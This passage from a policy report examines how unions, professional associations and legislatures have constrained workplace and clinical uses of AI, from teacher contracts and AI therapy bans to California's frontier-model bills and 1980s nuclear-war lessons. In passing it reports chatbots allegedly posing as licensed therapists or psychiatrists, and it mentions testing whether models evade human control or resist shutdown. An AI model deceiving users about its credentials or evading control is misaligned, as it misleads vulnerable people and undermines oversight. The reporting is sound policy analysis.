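Those extra words narrow the clause. If a teacher retires and the district uses software instead of hiring a replacement, the clause probably does not apply, because nobody has lost a job. Cutting a classroom assistant's hours may also be allowed, since the final wording no longer mentions hours. A district that dismissed staff two years after buying a tool could argue that the dismissals were neither immediate nor foreseeable at the time of purchase. VanDassor called the result "a start" that the union would build on next time.

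The local did better on evaluation. The district cannot discipline teachers, transfer them against their will or decline to renew their contracts solely because of AI-generated data. Teachers must also take part in choosing, introducing and assessing new tools, but they have no veto, so the district could hear their objections to another compulsory phonics tool and still buy it.

These gains are more impressive than they look because Minnesota law does not require public employers to negotiate matters of managerial policy, which include the "utilization of technology." The state's courts do require bargaining over a policy's effects on working conditions when those effects can be separated from the policy itself. Rob Weil, the union's adviser at the AFT, argued along these lines in St Paul. He said a district may treat buying laptops as management's business, but AI affects how people teach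 and so belongs in bargaining.

The St. Paul teachers' union reached this agreement without striking. According to the Star Tribune's *St. Paul schools, teachers reach deal on new two-year contract*, it was the first in nearly 20 years that the two sides had settled before the school year and without a mediator. Teachers had threatened to walk out in each of the previous four rounds of bargaining. The district also wanted voters to approve a $37.2 million annual tax increase that November, and the union had agreed to campaign for it. The district therefore had good reasons to avoid a fight, and they may have mattered as much as the arguments about AI.

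State law can prevent other locals from copying the St Paul clauses. ISEA (2026), from the Iowa State Education Association, contains AI principles and definitions written in the form of a contract. But a 2017 Iowa law bars most public employees, including teachers, from bargaining over evaluation procedures, staff reductions or transfers, the subjects on which St Paul's teachers won their protections. An Iowa district could still adopt similar rules as policy, but the school board could later change them without asking the union.

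### Houston's secret formula

Teachers in Texas cannot bargain collectively, so Houston's local union went to court. From 2011 the Houston Independent School District used a value-added score to evaluate many of its teachers. Such a score compares pupils' test results with those a statistical model predicts from their earlier tests, and attributes the difference to the teacher. SAS, a software company, calculated the scores and kept its method secret. In 2012 the district set a goal of removing 85 per cent of the teachers whose scores it rated ineffective.

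The Houston Federation of Teachers, an AFT affiliate, and several teachers sued in 2014. Their most successful argument relied on the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and it ran roughly as follows:

1. A public body may not take away someone's property without due process of law.
2. A teacher whose contract or state law protects her job has a property interest in keeping it.
3. Due process entitles her to know the reasons for a dismissal in enough detail to show that they are mistaken.
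4. The district treated low scores as a reason for dismissal, but neither she nor the district could check a score, because SAS would not reveal its equations and computer code.
5. She therefore had no fair chance to show that her score was wrong, and the district's procedure violated her rights.

The fourth premise was mostly a question of fact, and the evidence for it was good. An expert for the teachers testified that nobody could verify the scores without information that SAS kept secret, and the district offered nothing to rebut this. Mistakes were also plausible, since a clerk could enter data wrongly or a programmer could make a coding error. Correcting one teacher's score could change the scores of others, which gave the district a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected.

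The third premise was more open to argument. Employers have always relied on judgements that nobody can fully reconstruct, such as a principal's impression of a lesson. But a teacher can challenge that impression at a hearing by questioning the principal and calling witnesses who saw the lesson, whereas she cannot challenge a number in this way when its calculation is secret.

In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the due-process claim could go to trial. He rejected the teachers' other main claims, including the argument that the scores were too irrational for the district to use. A government policy can survive that kind of challenge if it has even a loose connection to a legitimate aim. A federal appeals court had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 about Florida's system, which judged some teachers by the results of pupils they had never taught.

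The district settled in October 2017. It agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores as long as the teachers could not verify them, to set up a panel that included teachers to discuss evaluation, and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. It had already stopped using SAS's scores because the school board had split evenly in 2016 over renewing the company's contract. Congress had also ended the federal pressure on states to evaluate teachers by test results. The lawsuit was therefore not the only reason the district dropped the scores, but it turned a decision the board could have reversed into a binding commitment.

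The case ended in a settlement rather than a final judgment, and Judge Smith's ruling does not bind other courts. It still gives unions a useful argument wherever a public employer uses an AI system that it cannot explain. The argument would not work in the same way against a private school, because the Constitution's due-process guarantee restrains governments. The judge also wrote that "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". Houston therefore had to stop relying on a secret formula, but SAS could keep the formula secret and sell its scores to other districts.

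### Withdrawing a government programme

Opponents of a technology can also persuade governments to stop using it. inBloom, a non-profit launched in 2013 with about $100 million from the Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation, offered to store school records for whole states in one system, so that different educational programs could use the same data. The system could hold several hundred kinds of information about each pupil, including family circumstances and disciplinary records.

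Parents led the opposition. One of the most prominent in New York was Leonie Haimson, who later petitioned the city for a moratorium on AI in schools. Parents objected that states would hand over sensitive records without asking them, and that private companies could then get access to those records. Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance came out the same year and must have made people more receptive to these objections. inBloom's managers replied that its security was better than that of most districts. That may well have been true, but it did not address the objection that parents had never agreed to share the data.

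One state after another left inBloom. In the spring of 2014, New York's legislature barred the state's education department from giving pupils' data to the organisation, which announced that April that it would close. The state teachers' union had also turned against inBloom, which became part of the union's dispute with the education commissioner over standardised tests. The union strengthened the opposition in the state capitol, but parents had done much of the early work, so the result can't easily be credited to the union alone.

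inBloom was easy to close because it depended on a few states and had no other customers. Its closure did not stop schools from collecting data or sharing them with suppliers. *The Legacy of inBloom* (2017), by Monica Bulger, Patrick McCormick and Mikaela Pitcan, credits the controversy with a much wider debate, in which state legislators introduced more than 400 bills on pupils' privacy. Some of those bills became laws that bind educational software companies directly, so the campaign eventually reached suppliers as well as schools.

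South Korea's AI textbooks were a much larger programme. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government planned to introduce them from March 2025 in mathematics, English and computing, starting with a few year groups. The software would adjust exercises to each pupil and show teachers how the class was doing. Official status mattered because schools must use official textbooks and the state helps pay for them.

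The Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union and many parents opposed the plan. In 2024, more than 56,000 people signed a petition to the National Assembly asking the government to hold off. The signatories worried about screen time and children's reading, and teachers complained that the government was rushing. Supporters hoped the software would help pupils whose parents could not afford private tutors, a serious concern in a country where most children have extra lessons outside school.

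The opposition Democratic Party, which controlled the National Assembly, voted in December 2024 to reclassify the textbooks as supplementary material. The acting president vetoed the bill in January. By then the education ministry had backed down and let schools decide whether to use the textbooks in the first year, and only about a third did. Yoon lost office in April 2025 over his attempt to impose martial law, and the Democratic candidate, Lee Jae-myung, won the election in June. The Assembly passed the change again in August, and it became law.

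The union's arguments were much the same in January and August, but by August the country had a new president. The union and the parents helped make the textbooks unpopular and gave the Democratic Party a reason to adopt the issue, but they probably would not have won so soon if Yoon had stayed in office. Schools may still choose the software, although they no longer have to use it and have less money to pay for it. The publishers that had invested in the textbooks were left with a far smaller market, and some went to court.

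The Korean case is encouraging for AI-risk campaigners, but it also shows that a policy that depends on one party's victory can disappear after the next election. A sudden reversal can badly damage companies that have followed a government's plans, which gives developers a reason to resist even a mild rule if they expect it to change with each government.

### California's law on AI-only firing

California's labour movement tried to give every worker a protection similar to the one in St Paul's contract. In 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored. The bill would have barred employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have had to look at other evidence, such as the worker's personnel file or colleagues'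 views.

SB 7 would also have required employers to tell workers in advance about automated systems used for a wide range of employment decisions, and let workers request the data behind some of those decisions. Business groups argued that the notice requirement would cover ordinary scheduling software. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He accepted that automated systems could harm workers, but objected to the bill's "unfocused notification requirements" and to restrictions he thought too broad.

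In 2026 McNerney introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, and Newsom signed it. The main change seems to have been that it dropped the general advance notice, which left a bill about discipline and dismissal. The unions kept the part that was easiest to defend in public, that a person should decide whether someone loses her job, but gave up a duty that would have told far more workers which systems their employers were using. Unions elsewhere that want to copy the law should compare the signed text with SB 7 line by line, because lobbyists often win concessions in the definitions.

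The labour federation had persisted for two years, and public concern about AI had grown in that time. Newsom was also in his last year as governor and may have wanted to leave office on better terms with the unions. Still, he had named his objections in the veto message, and it is reasonable to think that changing the proposal to meet them made the difference. In South Korea, by contrast, the reformers got past a veto with much the same proposal after a new president took office.

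The law's weak point is the word "only". A manager who receives a list of the 20 lowest-rated drivers from a computer could glance at each file and approve all 20 dismissals. Whether that counts as human judgement will depend on how thorough a review regulators and courts demand. The St Paul contract has the same weakness, because it forbids discipline based "solely" on AI-generated data. But St Paul's teachers have a union that can take a grievance to arbitration, while most workers in California have no union.

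### Reaching a developer's training decisions

None of these victories stopped a company from training a more capable model. Among the contracts, the screenwriters' notice clause came closest, since the guild may learn through it that a studio has sold scripts to an AI developer. The clause binds the studio but not the developer, which could train on other material.

A large school district might refuse to buy from any developer that trains models on pupils' work, but companies can meet that demand with a separate version of the product. OpenAI, for example, does not by default train on what people type into its education products, but it continues to develop the underlying models. To affect those models, buyers would have to make their purchases depend on how the developer tests all its systems, and represent enough revenue for the developer to care. A single district doesn't represent enough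 revenue, but a group of states or the federal government might.

Courts can rule on how AI models are trained if someone owns the training data. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It agreed to destroy the pirated copies, but it did not have to withdraw models or stop training new ones. The judge had already ruled that training on books the company had bought was lawful. Copyright can therefore make some training data more expensive, but it applies equally to dangerous and harmless models.

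Teachers would also have trouble bringing such a case. Under American copyright law, an employer usually owns what its employees write for their jobs, so a district may own a teacher's lesson plans. A union could bargain for teachers to keep the copyright. That would protect their work and perhaps earn them some money, but it would do little about the catastrophic risks that AI campaigners worry about.

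A legislature can regulate AI developers whether or not they employ the union's members or sell to their schools. In 2024, California came close to regulating training itself with SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure that it could shut the model down. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, urged Governor Newsom to sign the bill, although the bill had little to do with digital replicas, which concerned the union's members most.

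Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed SB 53, the disclosure law now in force, which leaves out the shutdown requirement. As with the bill on AI-only firing, the legislature passed a broad bill, the governor objected, and a narrower one became law the next year. The firing bill kept its central demand, but the frontier bill lost its duties on training, which many campaigners had wanted most.

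The actors' union could lend its name and its members' fame to the campaign for SB 1047, but it had no more leverage over AI developers than a teachers' union has. A teachers' union could probably help most by persuading a governor who wants its support on other matters. It could also ask a legislature to enact the duties that SB 1047 would have imposed, unless Congress has overridden state laws by then.

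## Using professional authority, standards and licensing

A professional association can use expert testimony, practice guidelines, codes of ethics, the accreditation of training courses and its influence over who may lawfully practise, instead of contracts and strikes. Outsiders can ignore most of this until a court, an insurer or a government gives it force.

### How professional advice becomes binding

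Legislators and regulators can base bills and rules on expert testimony, though the testimony itself has no legal force. In November 2025, staff of California's licensing board for therapists and social workers held a listening session on AI, with speakers from three associations. A paper for the board's next meeting suggested that the board consider regulations like those it already has on advertising and telehealth (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Such regulations would bind every licensee, including those who don't belong to an association.

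Doctors have practice guidelines on matters such as when to order a scan. They may depart from a guideline, but if a patient sues, lawyers can use it as evidence of what a competent doctor would have done. Insurers can also pay only if doctors follow it. A guideline on checking AI diagnoses could therefore change medical practice without a new law.

A code of ethics is weak if the association's only sanction is to expel a member who can carry on working. It becomes much stronger when a state writes it into licensing rules. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers have no force until a state's highest court adopts them. Nearly every state has adopted some version, and a lawyer who breaks it can lose her licence. In 2024 the association issued non-binding advice that the duties of competence and confidentiality, which are already binding, apply to lawyers' use of generative AI.

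Legislatures can also create a professional duty directly. Under California's AB 1979, clinics and doctors must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed person exercises independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. A breach will count as unprofessional conduct, which licensing boards can punish, as Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains.

Accreditation works through licensing too. American states normally license only doctors who trained at an accredited medical school or whose foreign training passed extra checks. The accrediting body could therefore require every American medical school to teach how diagnostic AI fails.

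Licensing laws have the widest effect, because they can stop people and companies outside the profession from doing its work. Illinois has used this power against AI companies.

### Illinois's law on AI therapy

The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-IL) has about 5,000 active members. In May 2025, NASW-IL (2025) described a bill on AI therapy as its own initiative and thanked members for their calls and emails. It worked with two Democratic legislators and the state's licensing department, which advised on the text. NASW-IL also credited the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois and the state medical society with crucial support.

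The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act passed both chambers unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 1 August 2025. The act does not address loss of control over AI.

Under the main prohibition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, neither individuals nor companies may provide, advertise or otherwise offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

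The act also limits how licensed professionals may use AI. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. It may also help with scheduling, billing and notes, but if it works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first agree in writing. With that consent, a therapist could have software write up a recorded session, but she could not let it send the client coping strategies at night, even if she read the messages the next morning.

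The department can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The act gives clients no right to sue.

How the act applies to general-purpose chatbots is less clear. The act defines therapy to include any service meant to "improve" someone's mental health, but exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. A chatbot that comforts a grieving user may do what a therapist does even if its maker never calls it therapy. NASW-IL told members that the act covers apps offering emotional support in a therapeutic manner. Many people who want help turn to general-purpose chatbots, so a narrow reading would leave much of this use outside the act.

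Enforcement depends on complaints. The maker of Ash, an AI therapy app, blocked users in Illinois while it waited for clarity about the law, according to *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news. The threat of a fine can evidently change a company's behaviour. It is unclear whether the department has fined anyone, or whether people who lost access to Ash found a therapist, switched to ChatGPT or went without help.

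### Similar laws and a veto

By November 2026, seven states had restrictions on AI therapy chatbots that Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) calls bans. States' approaches differ widely, as National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* shows. Utah, which is not among the seven, regulates the chatbots but allows them to operate.

| Rule for AI companies | States |
|---|---|
| A qualified professional must provide therapy | Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont |
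| No AI therapy chatbots, and no claim that AI can provide therapy | Nevada |
| No presenting AI as a therapist; health plans may not pay for AI therapy from 2027 | Colorado |
| No presenting AI as a mental health professional | Tennessee |
| Mental health chatbots allowed if they disclose that they are AI | Utah |

In Tennessee, a company can probably keep the same product and change its advertising. By contrast, the bill text from the Rhode Island General Assembly copies the central sentence of Illinois's prohibition almost word for word. An association with a few thousand members had helped write the Illinois prohibition.

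Nevada's law took effect a month before Illinois's. It also stops schools from using AI as a counsellor, psychologist or social worker, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a guide on an app company's website. That clause protects school staff who may belong to a teachers' union, and unions in other states could copy it.

California's attempt failed. Associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers sponsored SB 903 with the National Union of Healthcare Workers. The state's labour federation, school counsellors and parent-teacher association supported it. The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903*, and the Senate voted for it unanimously.

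Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, despite near-unanimous votes and the support of a coalition of unions and professions. He thought it too broad and objected to one part that would have required clinicians to approve routine screening decisions directly. He invited a narrower version, much as he had with the bill on AI-only firing, and the bill's author plans to try again in the session that opens on 7 December.

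### The psychologists' warnings

In December 2024 the American Psychological Association wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, about "entertainment" chatbots that pose as companions or therapists. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes the association's main argument, which is that licensing laws forbid unqualified people to call themselves psychologists because patients who believe them could be harmed, and that a chatbot making the same claim poses the same danger. The association cited two lawsuits by parents against Character.AI, whose users can talk to invented characters. In one, a mother alleged that a chatbot had told her son, who later died by suicide, that it had been a licensed therapist since 1999.

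The FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025 into the risks that companion chatbots pose to children, as reported in Associated Press' *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids’ access to AI chatbots* (2025). The FTC demanded information from companies and imposed no penalty. The inquiry came nine months after the letter, and by then lawsuits and news reports about chatbots and children had caused widespread alarm. The letter may have helped prompt the inquiry, but the timing alone is weak evidence that it did.

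States came closer to doing what the psychologists had asked. In 2025 California extended its protection of professional titles to AI, so a chatbot may not imply that a licensed person is giving its advice. Pennsylvania used an existing law, suing Character.AI's owner in May 2026 under the state's decades-old Medical Practice Act. A state investigator posing as a depressed user had talked to "Emilie", a character that allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. Mondaq's *No AI Law, No Problem* reports that users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

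The company argues in its defence that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer, according to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*. New York's Senate has passed a bill that would rule out this kind of defence for chatbots in the state. By October the company was in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general had asked for protections for its users' data and for children in any sale, according to Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Their filing was about privacy and consumer protection, so the licensing argument is only one of several tools states have used.

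These actions reach AI companies, unlike most rules that unions have won from employers. But they concern what a product claims to be and how people use it, not how its developer trains the underlying model.

### Doctors and the terms of use

The American Medical Association (AMA) has mostly tried to set the terms on which doctors use AI rather than keep it out of medicine. It prefers the phrase "augmented intelligence", which stresses that the software assists a person. In its policies since 2018, the AMA has asked for evidence that tools work, disclosure of how developers built and tested them, and stricter oversight where the risk to patients is greater. It also wants to stop insurers from using AI to refuse care without a proper medical review.

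The American Medical Association's 2019 policy on liability comes close to one of the AI-risk campaigners' demands. The AMA argued that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems are best placed to manage failures, and so should accept liability and carry insurance. It also argued that a hospital should be liable if it requires doctors to use a system and leaves them no way to reduce its risks. This would save doctors money, but it would also give developers and hospitals a reason to prevent errors that an individual doctor could not detect.

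California's legislature passed a related rule in AB 2575, which would have stopped developers and deployers of clinical AI from blaming harm on a professional's failure to override the AI. Newsom vetoed that bill too, but for different reasons. He objected to the legal test in its retaliation clause and to having the labour commissioner judge medical questions.

Doctors have good reason to prefer conditions on AI use to a ban. In AMA surveys, the share of doctors using AI at work rose from 38 per cent in 2023 to 66 per cent in 2024. Much of that software shortens their paperwork, while therapy chatbots compete with therapists for clients. Self-interest would therefore lead doctors to favour conditions and therapists to favour a ban. But the risks also differ, because a doctor can correct a bad AI draft of her notes, while nobody may be monitoring a chatbot's conversation with a suicidal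 teenager.

### Public protection or market protection

Illinois's licensing department said the law would protect both patients and the jobs of behavioural health workers (IDFPR, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). Supporters of California's bill also wanted to prevent AI from displacing professionals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026).

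Economists have long suspected that professions cite safety to keep out cheaper rivals, and there is good evidence of this from medicine. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), Morris Kleiner and colleagues compared American states that gave nurse practitioners more independence with states that required more supervision by doctors. Stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 per cent. Doctors' organisations had defended the rules as necessary for patients' safety, but the study found no sign of better results in infant mortality or malpractice premiums, which are fairly crude measures of quality.

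The professions reply that patients often cannot tell good treatment from bad until it has harmed them. A licensed therapist has trained for years, has to keep confidences and can lose her livelihood for misconduct, while a chatbot has no licence that a regulator could revoke. This is a strong argument for some regulation, but it does not show that a profession speaks for the public, and two facts count against that claim. First, professions disagree with one another. The California Medical Association opposed SB 903 unless it was amended, while the psychologists' association sponsored it. Second, associations do not include everyone in their own profession. NASW-IL says it represents more than 20,000 licensed social workers, but only about a quarter of them are active members.

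People who use chatbots may also want something different. The Assembly committee cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents with mental health difficulties had used a chatbot for support, and most of those found it helpful. Users may feel helped without getting better, and may not notice a harm that a clinician would, but the survey gives no evidence that they wanted a ban.

Motives are hard to establish, so the effects of each clause are a better guide to whether it protects the public or protects professionals from competition. Banning a chatbot from calling itself a licensed therapist prevents deception and leaves patients free to use it, but allowing only licensed people to provide therapy excludes the chatbot whether or not it works.

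Whether a rival can enter the field by proving its product safe also matters. SB 903 made an exception for tools that the Food and Drug Administration had approved for therapeutic conversations. Illinois's act has no such exception, so even excellent trial results would not exempt a chatbot from the ban. In one encouraging 2017 trial of 70 college students, those who used a scripted chatbot called Woebot for two weeks had less depression than those given an e-book. The trial was short and tested a simple system, so it is weak evidence of how today's chatbots handle a crisis.

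A profession looks less self-interested when it accepts burdens on its own members. Illinois therapists have to get written consent, take responsibility for the AI's output and risk the same fines as a company. Exemptions deserve suspicion, though. The Illinois act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so its limits on using AI do not apply to psychiatrists. In Rhode Island, Baker (2026) asked senators to oppose a similar bill partly because it covered mental health providers but not physicians, pastoral counsellors or school-based providers. The drafters of such bills should explain why it would be dangerous for AI to detect emotions in a social worker's office but not in a psychiatrist's.

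SB 903's clause on screening, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care, was the hardest to judge. TechNet, a technology industry group, said the clause would create a "clinician bottleneck" when every county in California was short of behavioural health workers. The healthcare workers' union replied that companies were introducing AI fastest at this stage. The union has complained to regulators about an online screening tool at Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider, which denies that the tool uses AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions. Requiring a clinician's approval would guarantee work for union members and might save a patient the software had misjudged. To judge the clause, regulators would need to compare how many urgent cases automated screening misses with how many patients get worse while waiting for a person.

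The case for a complete ban is weakest on access to care. *Illinois Outlaws AI in Therapy Sessions* quotes a commentator with experience in performance psychology and technology who warned that a ban may limit help for people in rural areas or on long waiting lists. NASW-IL's legislative director called the idea that AI can fill the shortage "a dangerous myth". He may be right, but the act does not train or pay for any additional therapists. An association would be more credible if it asked for more public clinics as well as a ban.

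### Antitrust limits on professional codes

American associations can legally lobby for a law that restricts their competitors, but an agreement among their members to impose the same restriction can violate antitrust law, as *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) shows.

The society's code of ethics forbade members to bid against each other on price. Clients had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The Justice Department sued under the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The engineers replied that price competition would encourage cheap, careless designs for buildings and bridges, which would endanger the public.

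The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether low bids lead to dangerous work. Under the Sherman Act, a court asks how an agreement affects competition. Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so a profession could not justify its agreement by arguing that competition was harmful. The Court accepted that some ethical rules, plausibly including a rule against deceptive advertising, may help competition. But it upheld an order that barred the society from even stating in its official policies that competitive bidding was unethical.

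A psychologists' code that forbade members to pose as human while using a chatbot would probably be safe, because it would prevent deception. A code that forbade them to work for any company developing AI therapy would be much riskier. The association would have to argue that patients are safer without the competing product, which is close to what the engineers argued. In 1986 the Court also ruled against a group of Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, saying the refusal protected the quality of care.

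The same problem could affect a computing association whose members agreed not to train models above a certain size, or AI companies that agreed to pause together. A court might accept a justification based on a specific danger, but the parties could not rely on this. Unions have more protection because antitrust law largely exempts employees who act together over their working conditions. Self-employed therapists and engineers generally have no such exemption.

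Licensing boards can also break antitrust law. Dentists controlled North Carolina's dental board, which told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth after dentists complained about the non-dentists' low prices. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that such a board has no immunity unless the state actively supervises it. Illinois reduced this risk by having a state department enforce its therapy law. Campaigners who want a binding limit on AI development are similarly better off with a statute than with a professional pledge that members must obey.

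### Authority on frontier risks

Computing associations have the most relevant expertise on frontier AI but little control over who builds it. The Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code of ethics calls for extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. If a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, members should reassess them often, "or it should not be deployed". This wording is very useful to AI-risk campaigners, but nobody in the United States needs a licence to train an AI model, so an engineer who ignores the code can lose her membership but keep her job. The body that runs engineers' licensing exams dropped its software exam in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it since 2013.

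Technical standards offer computing associations a better opportunity. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how their safety plans incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. A respected standard for testing whether a model can evade human control could therefore influence those plans without a new law. Illinois's auditors could also use it as a benchmark.

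Companies know that standards matter, and they can afford to send people to the meetings where standards are set. In 1980 steel producers recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic electrical conduit, which competed with steel conduit, in its model code. They won narrowly, and the Supreme Court later held that antitrust law applied to what they had done. A computing association that writes a standard for frontier AI should limit how many votes the developers' employees can cast.

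Teachers' expertise on AI is limited to how pupils use it, and other professions have similar limits. Doctors can testify about how quickly an epidemic would fill intensive care and which patients would die if a cyberattack disabled a hospital's computers. Most have no special knowledge of whether an AI model could help a novice make a pathogen, which is a question for microbiologists and people who run controlled tests. Physicians who campaigned against nuclear war likewise understood burns better than missile defence. Psychologists can speak about emotional dependence on chatbots and susceptibility to persuasion, but not about whether a model is likely to resist being shut down.

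Some of the campaigners' claims lie outside any one profession's expertise, including those about the probability of human extinction, when superintelligence might arrive, and whether a pause in one country would simply let another overtake it. Computer scientists know more than most people about the first two, but they disagree widely, and an association that announced a single answer would be hiding that disagreement. Whether to give up some of AI's benefits for more safety is a question of values, on which a doctor's opinion should count the same as anyone else's.

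A campaigner should therefore ask each association for a statement that its members could defend under hostile questioning. A medical association could say, "Our hospitals could not treat the victims of an engineered pandemic, so developers should test for that danger before release." The association could also say that outside specialists should design the tests. If it instead signed a letter giving the odds of an AI takeover, an opponent could easily undermine the letter by asking how the association's members had worked out those odds.

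## Asking members to act on a distant danger: nuclear weapons and climate change

In the early 1980s, campaigners against nuclear weapons asked American teachers, doctors and factory workers to act on a danger far outside their daily work. Most campaigners wanted a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Climate campaigners later made similar requests to some of the same unions.

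### The NEA's teaching unit on nuclear war

The NEA was an early supporter of the cause. In 1982 it endorsed a week of events on nuclear war run by the group Ground Zero, along with the group's curriculum for high schools and colleges, Education Week reported. The next spring its Vermont affiliate organised a student forum on arms control, and the national union awarded it a peace trophy for the event, according to the same newspaper.

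The National Education Association then helped to produce *Choices* (1983), a unit of ten lessons for junior high school pupils, who are usually between 12 and 14. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science-policy group in Massachusetts, developed it with the association and its Massachusetts affiliate. The lessons cover the first atomic bomb, personal conflicts, negotiation, the arms race, relations with the Soviet Union and ways to reduce the risk of war. In the last one, pupils choose a project that lets them act on what they have learned.

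*The Scandal of Peace Education*, a Commentary article opposing the lessons, gives the most detailed account of them and quotes them at length. Pupils looked at a picture of a mushroom cloud, heard accounts of Hiroshima and discussed their feelings. Later they drew circles on a map of their city to show what a one-megaton bomb would do at different distances. Suggestions for the final project included writing to the president, asking legislators about arms control and finding out whether a local factory made weapons.

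Some of the material was wrong. In one exercise, groups of pupils divided 20 tokens among parts of the national budget and then saw the supposedly correct answer, which gave nine to defence. Commentary pointed out that defence took between 26 and 29 per cent of the federal budget, or five to six tokens. Leaving out interest on the national debt, as the worksheet did, would have raised defence's share only to about a third.

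The unit also included a story about Japanese monkeys that learned to wash sweet potatoes. Once the hundredth monkey had learned, the knowledge supposedly spread from mind to mind through almost the whole tribe. Pupils were meant to see themselves as possible hundredth monkeys in preventing nuclear war. The knowledge never spread that way, and a scientists' organisation should have caught the mistake.

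The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), led by Albert Shanker, objected to more than the errors. In its 1983 resolution *Teaching, Curriculum and Propaganda*, the AFT accepted that teachers may campaign as citizens, including through their union, and that all teaching materials have some bias. But it argued that teachers in the classroom should help pupils judge for themselves, and that a national union confuses the two roles when it campaigns on an issue and also promotes lessons about it. The AFT particularly objected to materials that encouraged children to lobby their representatives and collect signatures. It warned that parents would come to distrust teachers and that critics of public schools would benefit.

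The NEA's own programme gave some support to the AFT's position. *The Radical Agenda of the NEA*, on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, quotes the NEA's legislative programme for 1984–85. The union wanted a freeze and courses on nuclear war for all grades that would "demonstrate strategies for disarmament". A teacher who believed that deterrence kept the peace would have had trouble teaching such a course fairly.

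The AFT had other reasons to attack the NEA. The two unions were competing for members, and Shanker was a committed anti-communist who supported a strong defence. That March, the education scholar Chester Finn had accused the NEA of sympathy for communism and praised the AFT as "securely moored", according to Education Week's *In The Press* (1983). The AFT's rule was also somewhat inconsistent, because the union reserved the right to help prepare lessons on labour history, a subject on which a union is unlikely to be neutral.

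In July 1983 President Reagan told the AFT's convention that it stood in "bright contrast" to those whose curriculum guides seemed aimed at "frightening and brainwashing American schoolchildren". The Reagan Library's text of the speech (1983) does not name the NEA, but TIME's *Education* identifies the two guides he meant as *Choices* and one about the Ku Klux Klan. About 100 delegates walked out as he began to speak, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Teacher group hears plea by Reagan for school plan*. Two months later, when children testified to a congressional panel about nuclear war, a Republican member said the panel should be discussing the "controversial curriculum guides" instead, Education Week reported.

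The unit's defenders replied that children were already afraid. In the introduction to *Choices*, the Harvard psychiatrist John Mack wrote that adults had met these fears with silence or unconvincing reassurance. Tony Wagner led Educators for Social Responsibility, a teachers' group that promoted similar courses. In the Los Angeles Times' *Controversy Over Nuclear Age Education* (1985), he said they taught pupils "not what to think, but how to think". He cited a survey in which half of high school students were deeply concerned about nuclear war, whereas a 1974 study had found this worry in only 7 per cent of teenage boys. Commentary replied that amateurs with political aims had carried out most such surveys, and that children get their fears from adults. Neither side had good evidence on whether the lessons made pupils more or less afraid.

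The NEA's president, Mary Futrell, defended the union's positions more generally in Christianity Today's *We Are Turning the Public Schools Around*. She said that schools are part of society, that pupils will have to face questions of war and peace, and that elected delegates had voted on them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a teachers' union should not have a view on nuclear weapons, but not to the AFT, which agreed that a union may have one.

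*Choices* remained in use after the dispute. About three years later, *Commentary* complained that the public criticism had soon faded and counted the unit among the three most widely used guides on the subject. Some 2,000 schools took part in a week of programmes on nuclear war in November 1983, according to a Union of Concerned Scientists spokesman quoted in Education Week's *Educators Issue ‘Parent Advisory’ On Post-Nuclear-War TV* (1983). Cities including Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Milwaukee began teaching the subject in their schools, but there is no sign that any of this changed arms policy.

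Some people who wanted the subject taught also complained about bias. The Christian Science Monitor's *More courses on nuclear issues* describes a Stanford survey of more than 70 curricula in the San Francisco Bay Area, most of which presented the issues "in a context of advocacy". Randall Forsberg, who wrote the original proposal for the freeze, thought many courses "dis-educate" pupils by dwelling on the weapons' destructive power and ignoring the theory of deterrence behind them.

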